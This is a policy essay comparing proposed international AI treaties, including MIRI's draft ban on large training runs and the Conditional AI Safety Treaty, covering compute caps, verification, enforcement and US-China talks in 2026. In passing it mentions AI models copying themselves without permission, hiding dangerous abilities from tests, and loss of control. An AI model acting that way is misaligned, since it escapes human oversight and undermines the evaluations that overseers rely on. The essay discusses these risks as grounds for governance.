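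The parties could consent to emergency action without delaying it by voting beforehand on what counts as an emergency and what the technical body may do in one. Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of national safety institutes the authority to pause development. A pause suits a fast procedure because the institutes can lift it. If the evidence for the pause turned out to be wrong, the laboratory would have lost a few weeks, for which the parties could compensate it. Destroying its chips would be much harder to put right, so that decision should wait for a vote.

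### Sharing benefits or slowing the spread

The stricter a treaty's cap on training compute, the less hardware the parties can safely give away to attract members. A country that gives up frontier AI might ask for 1,000 H100s in return, for its hospitals and universities. That many chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but would need eight years to exceed one of 10²⁶.

*Verification for International AI Governance* argues that better monitoring would only slightly help agreements to share chips or knowledge. It finds that states can already verify these agreements, but only if the sender considers the risk of misuse tolerable, and it predicts that this risk will remain the main obstacle. The paper describes better prospects for pooling resources, because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses their contributions.

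A shared computing centre would therefore probably be safer than a gift of chips. The parties could also share results, such as a vaccine design or a fix for a software flaw, without sharing the model that produced them. This would leave the most valuable technology with the donors, so the recipients may ask for more in return.

### Three packages

Negotiators could combine the parts into many different agreements. Three examples show the range.

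A notification pact would consist of contact points, a list of reportable incidents, a yearly review meeting and a joint scientific report. Under a testing pact, each party would require developers to submit frontier models to its national institute, and the other parties would accept the results. A verified cap would combine a compute limit with a chip register, checks on declared chips, challenge inspections, a body that can find a party in breach, and penalties. The building times in the table are rough estimates.

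| | Notification pact | Testing with mutual recognition | Verified cap on training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks addressed | Accidents that cross borders, and governments mistaking them for attacks | Misuse of declared models, and some loss of control | Loss of control, misuse and the race itself |
| Intrusion | Low: governments choose what to send | Medium: testers examine models, and foreign auditors examine the testers | Very high: foreign inspectors enter data centres and chip factories |
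| Time to build | Months | 1–3 years | Up to 5 years, or less if the parties shut down whatever they cannot check |
| Members needed | Two to start | Most countries with frontier developers | The United States, China and the main chip-making countries |
| If one major power cheats | The others miss a warning | A dangerous model goes untested, though the others can bar it from their markets if they find out | The cheat may gain a decisive lead unless the others find out in time |

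Each package could lose some of its parts with little harm, but not others. The notification pact would be nearly worthless without the list of reportable incidents, because when a government reported nothing, the others could not tell whether nothing had happened or it had decided not to mention an incident. Dropping the scientific report would matter much less.

In the testing pact, mutual recognition of results depends on audits of the testing institutes. Without audits, developers would have a reason to move their testing to wherever it was easiest, and every other party would have to accept the certificate, so the most careless institute would in effect set the standard for all of them. Governments would probably most like to drop the audits, because audits expose their institutes to foreign criticism, but dropping mutual recognition would be safer. Developers would then have to repeat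 the tests in each country, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

A cap fails without the chip register, because parties could use hidden chips. It also fails without checks on use, because parties could use their declared chips however they liked. If efficiency rose sixfold a year and nobody could lower the cap, then after one year developers could stay within it and match what had previously taken a run six times the limit.

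Gan estimates how safety research and cheaper monitoring affect the length of a pause. In the model, a pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The countries need more monitoring as the time needed to catch up shrinks, and in the main example the pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, it can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months, while doubling it means that a pause is not worthwhile even at the start.

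A cap is also harder to sustain when the follower has as much compute as the leader. The follower would then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan assumes the payoffs, so the exact durations are only illustrative. Still, all three are far shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed.

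### Is a weak agreement worse than none?

Critics argue that a weak agreement can do harm because governments will trust it. The United States made a related argument in July 2001, when it rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), delivered in Geneva, the American negotiator Donald Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. Countries would have declared an almost random selection of their sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley concluded that the protocol would do little to deter violators or increase confidence, but would put secrets at risk.

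How much a clean inspection should reassure a government depends on how likely the inspection was to find a violation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret project. If an inspection that would find such a project one time in ten finds nothing, the chance is still 18%. If the inspection would find the project nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 2%. The weaker inspection does no harm unless politicians trust its result as much as they would the stronger one's, so inspectors should publish how often they expect to miss a violation.

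The introduction to Mahley (2001), *The Biological Weapons Convention*, reports that James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told a congressional hearing that completing the protocol, despite its clear imperfections, would improve the country's security. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) argued that if visits could expose secret defensive work, as the United States feared, they would also make a violator less confident of keeping a weapons programme hidden. This only partly answers the American concern, because the violator could work at a site it had not declared.

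The United States also declined to endorse further talks on that basis, as Whitehair and Brugger reported for the Arms Control Association. Other governments had objections too, so the protocol might have failed anyway. But holding out for something better did not produce it, and the convention still has no inspectors.

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that countries cheat when their security is at stake, so an agreement would restrain the United States but not its authoritarian rivals. Cheating is a serious problem for a cap, because a country that stopped training while relying on poor inspections could fall badly behind. It matters much less for a notification pact, because no country has to give up a model in return for a rival's promise to notify it.

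The testing pact falls somewhere in between, because customers and ministers may become less cautious when they see a certificate. Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning from Britain's testing institute that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A certificate should therefore list the tests run on a model and their results, and avoid the word "safe".

Supporters of a modest first agreement can also point to the parts a stronger one would reuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that if the major powers began tracking every AI chip now, a secret data centre would become much less likely. The chip register would remain useful even if a cap took years to negotiate. A good compliance record would be less useful, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave. A state that has reported its accidents for five years has kept an easy promise, which is weak evidence that it would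 stop training a model that could put it ahead.

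## How do the full drafts combine the components?

Several groups have drafted full agreements, and the two most detailed set opposite defaults for large training runs. The draft that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 would forbid these runs unless the parties make an exception. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would allow them unless testers find the risk unacceptable. MIRI's draft has fifteen articles with commentary, while the conditional treaty is a list of provisions that lawyers would still have to turn into articles.

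| Point | MIRI's agreement | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Training above 10²² FLOP, or a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Training above a threshold that testing institutes would set |
| Prohibition | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP, and some research | Nothing in advance, but development pauses if the risk is unacceptable |
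| Verification | Chip register, inspectors in data centres and factories, interviews, national intelligence | Audits of models, security and governance; records of chip sales and cloud use; inspections |
| Institution | US–China council with a technical body | Network of national testing institutes |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort | Each state enforces the rules itself |
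| Benefits | Supervised use of chips and existing models | None in the provisions, though the paper favours trade and benefit-sharing |
| Exit | 12 months' notice and the loss of all large clusters | No clause |

In 2026, Scher and colleagues published a shorter version of MIRI's paper that keeps the plan but omits the treaty text. It presents the agreement as a way to carry out a public statement from late 2025, which tens of thousands of people had signed. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

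### How MIRI's articles work together

The first article commits each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. The second defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't safely test for that, so the draft has the parties presume that anyone who exceeds the limits on AI development without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says. The parties can therefore use a compute limit to enforce the ban, even though nobody knows how to measure superintelligence.

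The limit has a few protections against gaming. Developers must count either their actual operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so they can't halve the total by switching to less precise arithmetic. A separate limit covers older models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public. People could keep using these models but not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP in one run. Negotiators would need to add a rule for a series of smaller runs on the same model, because this limit applies to each run separately.

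Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer needs approval for a training run that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and may use only training methods on an official whitelist. The whitelist also helps enforce the limits on research, because if inspectors found a new method in a company's code, they would treat it as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. A research division would sort sensitive work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research. The restrictions also cover research on more efficient AI chips, since a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

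Verification and incentives overlap as well. Only parties may own large clusters or make AI chips, so a country that joins can keep using its hardware under supervision. If inspectors cannot tell what a site's chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off, which gives it a strong reason to help the inspectors. The council can also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to stop a country from stockpiling them before leaving the treaty.

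When one party suspects another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The council can then demand more monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". A state that takes protective action must publicly state what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

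This procedure is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council decides by consensus, so either could block a finding that it was in breach. Any party may still take protective action on credible evidence without waiting for the council. Enforcement between the two would therefore depend on what each was willing to do alone, much as it does without a treaty. The draft partly reflects this by having both countries run their own verification programmes and requiring the technical body to give them everything it learns, unfiltered.

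The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in solving problems of alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology. Only the council can amend the text, but other parties may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years.

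### What "conditional" adds

Scholefield and colleagues let the testing institutes set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and add other measures. Above the threshold, a developer faces three kinds of audit. Public institutes test the model during development, with access to its inner workings where necessary. Accredited private firms can check whether the company protects its weights and code from theft. They can also audit its governance, which includes how it manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA assesses the safety culture of nuclear plants in a similar way, by visiting them, reading documents and interviewing employees.

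Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike several earlier proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory, so such a laboratory would face the same audits as a company.

The paper does not define "conditional", but the clause on pausing shows that development may continue only if the institutes are convinced the risk is acceptable. If they find the risk unacceptable, whether because of misuse or because people could lose control of the model, the states must make sure that development pauses.

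Those two sentences leave a gap when tests are inconclusive. If an institute is not convinced that a model is safe but has not determined that it is dangerous, the developer has failed to make its case under the first sentence, yet nobody has a duty to stop the developer under the second. Inconclusive tests may be the usual result for frontier models, so the treaty's strictness would depend largely on which reading is adopted.

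The condition lets governments sign without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Those that expect the models to pass give up little by signing, and those that expect them to fail get a way to stop them. Governments may also find it easier to promise a pause before they know whose company will have to pause. But after the first bad result, a country has to halt its own company based on a disputed test. The treaty has no rule for disagreements between institutes and no penalty for a state that ignores their verdict.

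### A drug company under both drafts

Suppose a company in Canada wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to discover new medicines. Ten thousand H100s, working at 40% of full speed, would need nearly five months. Canada has joined the agreement but has no seat on MIRI's council.

Under MIRI's agreement, the run is 50 times the limit. One article encourages research on drug discovery, provided it does not advance general cognitive abilities, but it does not exempt a training run from the separate article on compute. The company therefore needs a special exception, which the draft allows for medical technology among other uses. It would have to get through several stages:

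1. The technical body considers the request, and its director-general has to judge the project safe.
2. The United States or China can veto the exception.
3. The company shows officials its training code and data under supervision, possibly including patients' records and unpublished chemistry.
4. Inspectors from both countries, present at the data centre, check that the methods are on the whitelist and approve the run in writing.
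5. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause.

A model trained only on proteins and chemical reactions to predict whether a molecule will bind to its target might well get the exception. A language model that reads papers, writes software and plans experiments almost certainly would not, because it would also be a powerful general model. Many real projects fall between the two, and the draft has no test for telling narrow models from general ones. Commercial rivalry could also influence whether a project gets the exception.

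If the request failed, the company could train a model with 2% of the compute it wanted, subject to the usual approval. It could also adapt an older model or run existing ones on supervised chips. If it trained the large model anyway, it could not cite its purpose as a defence, because of the presumption about superintelligence. Canada would have to halt the run and report it. If Canada refused, the drug company's data centre could be sabotaged as a last resort.

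Under the conditional treaty, the company's obligations depend first on a compute threshold that the institutes have yet to choose. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the company could train without an audit, unless the institutes had added some other measure. If it were 10²⁵ FLOP, the level that the campaign group PauseAI has proposed, the company would need audits but no exception. Canada's institute might test the model after every 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean four tests during training and one at the end.

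Suppose the third test shows that the model can design poisons as easily as medicines. The treaty covers malicious use, so the institute could call for a pause until the company had secured the weights and restricted who could use the model. If no test found an unacceptable risk, the company would finish its model in about five months plus whatever time the audits took.

The two drafts could therefore favour different models. A general model that did well in the audits could go ahead under the conditional treaty but would almost certainly fail under MIRI's agreement. The narrow chemistry model has a better chance under MIRI's agreement, but it might be paused under the conditional treaty because of its skill with toxic molecules. MIRI's director-general could also refuse it for that reason, since the draft doesn't define "safe". Mistakes by officials would be more likely to deprive the world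 of a useful medicine under MIRI's agreement, and to let a dangerous model through under the conditional treaty.

### Is MIRI's ban worth its costs?

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI, end the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian governments. A critic can fairly say that most of these drawbacks are certain, while experts dispute the danger the agreement is meant to avert.

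They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that other industries take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Even a 2% risk would justify large sacrifices, but only if the agreement removed much of it. An agreement that lowered the risk only from 10% to 9%, because somebody cheated successfully, would be much less worthwhile than one that lowered it to 1%.

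Scher and colleagues respond to some drawbacks more convincingly than others. To limit leaks, officials would see data only under supervision, and military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. That would help, but they admit that other parties may think it unfair. On lost benefits, they point to existing models and the exceptions for narrow uses, which would preserve much of what AI can do today but not what a better general model might do. They have no way to preserve the American lead. They argue that winning a race to build something uncontrollable is worth nothing, which will persuade only a government that shares their view of the danger.

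Some critics would accept a halt but want a much shorter one, during which AI systems could help solve the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve it, while stronger ones may be misaligned. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer an agreement that can last for decades and that leaders can end early. However, both council members would have to consent to ending it early, so either could keep the ban in place for all countries still in the agreement.

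The draft's most serious problem may be its age. It restricts training new models but mostly leaves people free to run existing ones. Scher and colleagues justified this on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That is much harder to argue now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The research ban would still apply to work done by AI agents, but inspectors would have to find that work among billions of ordinary requests.

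The paper anticipates this problem, warning that once models can automate much of AI research, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive and might be impossible to verify. The claim that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" therefore applied to 2025. A version for 2027 would need either an article on inference or a rule requiring some existing models to be switched off.

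### Can the institutes judge the risk?

The conditional treaty depends on evaluations, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make these valid, reliable and comprehensive. They cite Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to guide a non-expert through the laboratory work. Righetti would design tests by first asking what result would convince policymakers to halt development.

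The drafts don't rely on any single test. The security and governance audits are better established in other industries, and would make an accident or theft less likely even when the model's abilities are uncertain. An institute could also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a developer's precautions keep the risk below a set level. Developers could then provide stronger evidence without a change to the treaty, moving from test results today to mathematical proofs later, if researchers find them.

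Safety cases suit nuclear power because engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for losing control of an AI model. If an institute insisted on one, every frontier developer would fail and the conditional treaty would become a ban. If it accepted the developer's best judgement, the condition would stop very little. The word "unacceptable" therefore matters as much here as the number 10²⁴ does in MIRI's draft, and governments would put pressure on whoever interprets it.

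In MIRI's paper, Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting for evidence, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear and a developer may pass the danger point before the next test. The conditional treaty seems the better choice if dangerous abilities develop gradually and show up in tests, while MIRI's treaty seems better if they appear suddenly or models can hide them.

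### Earlier and related drafts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares most of its articles with MIRI's agreement. It has the same limits on training and rules on chips, but gives power to a wider group of countries.

| Decision | MIRI's agreement | Annotated draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sits on the council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries |
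| Approving a challenge inspection | Both countries must agree | A majority of the council |
| Letting a medical model exceed 10²⁴ FLOP | The technical body, unless either country vetoes it | Two thirds of the council, if the director-general deems it safe |
| Keeping an emergency threshold for more than 30 days | Both countries must agree | A majority of the council |
| Who learns about declared training runs | The technical body, the United States and China | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |

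The Canadian company would have a better chance under the annotated draft, because neither the United States nor China could refuse it alone. Its secrets would also stay with the agency instead of going to two foreign governments. China could not block an inspection of its own territory, although in both drafts the country under inspection has to approve the inspectors. But a majority that included Russia and China could send inspectors into American laboratories, which the United States would be very unlikely to accept. MIRI's paper argues that a small council is better because it can act quickly and because the two leading powers will dominate any AI agreement anyway.

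The annotated draft is also stricter about research. It restricts all work on forms of AI other than machine learning, and all work that makes AI more efficient to use. MIRI's agreement restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect, and it explicitly protects work on specific applications. The narrower wording would be easier for scientists to accept, but it leaves more room to argue about what counts as a material advance.

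The compute-cap treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil is simpler. Scholefield and colleagues report that it sets a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of full speed would reach that in a month, so inspectors would have to worry about individual chips. Miotti and Wasil also want developers to provide evidence that a model is safe, as other dangerous industries must, rather than leaving regulators to prove it is dangerous. They concede that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, and suggest broader risk assessments in the meantime.

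Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two colleagues expanded the idea in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It starts with national laws and then adds international institutions, including an inspectorate and a joint laboratory. Unlike MIRI's agreement, it sets a fixed period, which gives governments a date to plan around, but researchers may not have solved the safety problems by then.

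### Newer proposals

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is in the national interest of both the United States and China, and so is the rational choice for each. That depends on how much each government values a lead and how likely it thinks it is to catch the other cheating. The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), argues that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Covering deployment matters because MIRI's agreement is weakest on how people use models that already exist.

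Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Like the conditional treaty, it would tie restraint to evidence, but the two sides would agree in advance on what counts as a warning. A list of specific signs leaves less to interpretation than "unacceptable risk". It could include a model copying itself without permission or completing a set research project without human help. The list would miss dangers that nobody had thought of, so the pact would also need a general clause, and the two sides would again argue over how to interpret it.

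The brakes would also have to work regardless of the developer's judgement at the time. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI resumed its tests despite the warning signs. A shared list would have helped only if it had required the company to stop and tell someone outside when those signs appeared.

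## In what order could the components be adopted?

MIRI's agreement and the conditional treaty both describe a finished arrangement. Governments are more likely to adopt the parts one at a time, and the order matters because companies can keep building until the first real limit takes effect. The four main proposals for where to begin are a UN framework convention, a deal between the United States and China, a treaty among willing states without those two, and a text that governments write now and adopt after a crisis.

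### Through the UN, or through Washington and Beijing

A UN framework convention would let every country join without accepting a limit on training. That suits most UN members. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China, so other countries want access at least as much as restraint. A first text would probably cover science, incident reports and technical help, and leave limits to a later protocol.

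The wait for that protocol could be very long. The tobacco convention took effect in February 2005, but its first protocol, on illicit trade, did not take effect until September 2018. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus could leave an AI text with only the weak terms that every country accepts.

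A deal between the United States and China would cover the two countries whose restraint matters most. Small groups can also negotiate quickly. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it took effect that October. But the three countries had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, and they succeeded only after leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspections. Washington and Beijing could begin with rules that need no inspectors, such as notices of accidents. A cap on training, however, would need inspections, because countries cannot detect a training run from abroad as they can an explosion in the atmosphere.

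Wilkinson and colleagues think neither the United States nor China can accept an enforceable agreement at present. In their view, the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot let outsiders see confidential model weights and training processes. Better verification tools might eventually meet China's objection. The point about the United States seems overstated, since regulating at home would not restrain Chinese developers, and an American government that feared those developers would have a reason to want a treaty.

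### Without the two powers

In February, Chatham House (2026) recommended developing solutions for AI governance in smaller settings and using major gatherings to scale them up later. Willing states could write testing standards, train inspectors and found the institution that Finland, Norway and others called for in September.

Such preparation can be useful even if the main treaty stalls. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, yet its preparatory commission has built about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. A similar commission trained inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention while states were still ratifying it, and inspections began in June 1997, weeks after it took effect.

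Money and motivation are the obvious problems. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI testing institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. They also say many middle powers are counting on AI for economic growth, which makes strict rules less attractive. A cap on training would still need the two powers to take part.

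### A text ready for a crisis

In a March 2026 Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after a disaster, such as an AI-driven financial collapse or the loss of control over a system. They therefore want governments to draft treaty texts now and settle the scope, main duties and wording. States would write the texts in modules so that they could adopt those that matched the crisis, and would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible.

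Their example is the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases. A draft led by the United States was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016. Likewise, the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, a year before negotiators needed them after Chernobyl.

The paper also examines why some crises lead to lasting rules. It credits the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis to four conditions: the harm was shared, suitable institutions already existed, the facts were clear, and somebody had the authority to act. COVID-19 was at least as urgent but produced little durable cooperation. Its origin was contested, scientific expertise became political, and governments could blame one another.

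An AI crisis could easily resemble the pandemic more than the financial crisis. If a Chinese system disabled American hospitals, only one side would be harmed, and the first argument would be about whether it was deliberate. The plan also defers difficult questions about enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until governments are ready to bring the text into force, which may be in the middle of an emergency. A loss of control severe enough to persuade everyone might also be irreversible. Relying on a crisis is therefore a poor strategy, but drafting a treaty in advance takes little effort, and states following any of the other routes could use the same text.

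### MIRI's six stages

The most detailed published sequence is in an appendix to the paper by Scher and colleagues, who call it a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It begins with the United States and China:

1. The two leaders renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and fund research on verification.
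2. Senior officials set up secure lines of communication. Each year, the two countries confidentially disclose the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems and the locations of data centres, but no weights or algorithms. They also give notice of very large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking how chips are used.
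4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

By early December 2026, the two governments had announced the understanding about human involvement in military decisions and the channel for incidents, which are parts of the first two stages. The promise about cyberattacks would be harder, because the victim of an attack often cannot tell whether AI planned it. A promise to spare hospitals and power grids from any cyberattack would avoid that problem, though investigators would still have to work out who was responsible.

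The stages have no dates, and nobody has to limit training until the fourth. If each of the first three took a year, starting in January 2027, the limits would begin in 2030. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against smaller first steps that let AI research continue, arguing that the danger probably won't become much clearer before it is too late. A quicker plan would run the first three stages at once, so that negotiators could discuss limits while engineers tested the equipment.

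Scher and colleagues also list steps that governments could take today. Most are preparations, such as mapping where chips are and working with China on standards for open-weight models that could help make biological weapons. Another is to refrain from building covert data centres. An honest government would give up little by doing this, and its later declarations would be easier to believe.

### Where the two governments stand

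At the UN on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected international governance of AI. Three days later, the White House announced the dialogue with China and said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of their leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen.

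On 16 November, three days before that meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and is meant to stop China from remotely using American-designed chips there, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

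In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he opposed. Business Standard quotes him as rejecting "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, has him opposing "globalist" regulation. If he objects only to globalist rules, he might still accept national ones, or a deal with China alone.

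Xi called at the talks for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That puts China closer to the language of a treaty. But endorsing human control is much easier than accepting foreign inspectors, and neither leader's statements amount to a proposal to limit training.

The United States could offer to lift its chip restrictions as part of a deal, or the restrictions could be a sign that it would rather keep its lead than make any deal. Their value in a negotiation may be falling. AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, as it builds its own supply. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, but if it catches up, an offer to lift the controls will be worth less to it. If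 the United States ever intends to make that offer, it should do so early.

The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI seems to be on the agenda, but mainly as a source of growth. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), an independent publication for the summit, lists innovation through technology, including "super intelligence", as one of its three themes. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts also expect AI to be a major topic. However, sources told the South China Morning Post in the summer that Washington had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw Miami as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026). Tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires in January, will compete with AI safety for the leaders'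 time.

### The case against starting

American opponents of a treaty think their country's lead in AI protects it. If that lead is only about six months, as MIRI estimated in 2025, China could secretly keep developing AI during an American pause and catch up before inspectors had finished installing their equipment. China would also learn how far ahead American systems were from the yearly disclosures in MIRI's second stage. This objection is strong while the technology for checking chip use is unfinished. Governments could postpone limits until trial inspections had worked, but supporters of a treaty think it is essential to act quickly.

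Delay can also cause deaths. If a better model would have found a treatment for a disease, some patients will die waiting for it. Notices and shared tests cause little delay by comparison, so this is mostly an argument against a cap. Opponents of a cap can still reasonably object to the early steps, because governments could later use a chip register created for information to enforce a ban.

The danger of concentrated power depends partly on the order in which the components are adopted. If inspectors start work years before a court exists to hear complaints about them, companies and small countries will have little protection in the meantime. States worried about this could insist that the first binding text include a right of appeal.

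### Treaty time and AI time

Past agreements took anywhere from months to more than a decade. The last column of the table applies each one's pace to talks that begin in January 2027.

| Agreement | Start | Text agreed | In force | At the same pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear accident notification | April 1986 (Chernobyl) | September 1986 | October 1986 | July 2027 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Early 2029 |
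| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first American draft) | 1968 | March 1970 | Mid-2031 |
| START, on US and Soviet nuclear arsenals | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | Mid-2039 |

These dates make the precedents look faster than they were, because both treaties built on earlier work. The Montreal Protocol followed a 1985 framework convention, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign its inspections to an agency that had existed since 1957. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that AI has no such agency, so an AI treaty would have to create one.

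The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, reports that all its authors expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, only a treaty that moved as fast as the accident convention would be ready in time. Such forecasts can move a lot. Before this update, even the author with the earliest dates put the chance of such AI arriving before 2029 at only 50%. But even if it arrived later, a treaty that took as long as START would still come too late.

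With political support, governments could have some components working by the end of 2027:

| Component | Within a year? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel with a list of reportable events | Yes | Two governments can agree on it, and it needs no new equipment |
| Shared testing methods | Yes | National institutes already run joint tests |
| Notice of large training runs | Yes, but on trust | Developers know the size of a run before it starts |
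| Declaration of the largest data centres | Yes | Satellites can help to check it |
| Register of new chips | Partly | Few factories make them, but inspectors would need access to those in China |
| Permanent inspectorate | No | It needs a founding treaty, staff and equipment |
| Cap on training, with data centres still running | No | The tools to check chip use are not ready |
| Assurance that no small hidden clusters exist | No | Such sites look like ordinary buildings |

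Governments could impose a cap sooner by switching off any computing they could not check. They would probably accept the disruption only after a severe shock, so anyone drafting a treaty for use in a crisis should include shutdown rules that specify, for example, which hospitals and utilities keep their computing.

### Company pauses as a bridge

Companies can act before there is a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

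The direct effect is small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most 7% of the delay. One likely reason is that other companies are still training, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research.

A pause by all the leading companies would presumably achieve more, but rivals that agree to pause might break competition law. Governments would need to permit such an agreement or require the pause themselves, and the Chinese government would have to do the same for Chinese developers. It would then be a small further step for each government to notify the other when its companies start or postpone a large training run.

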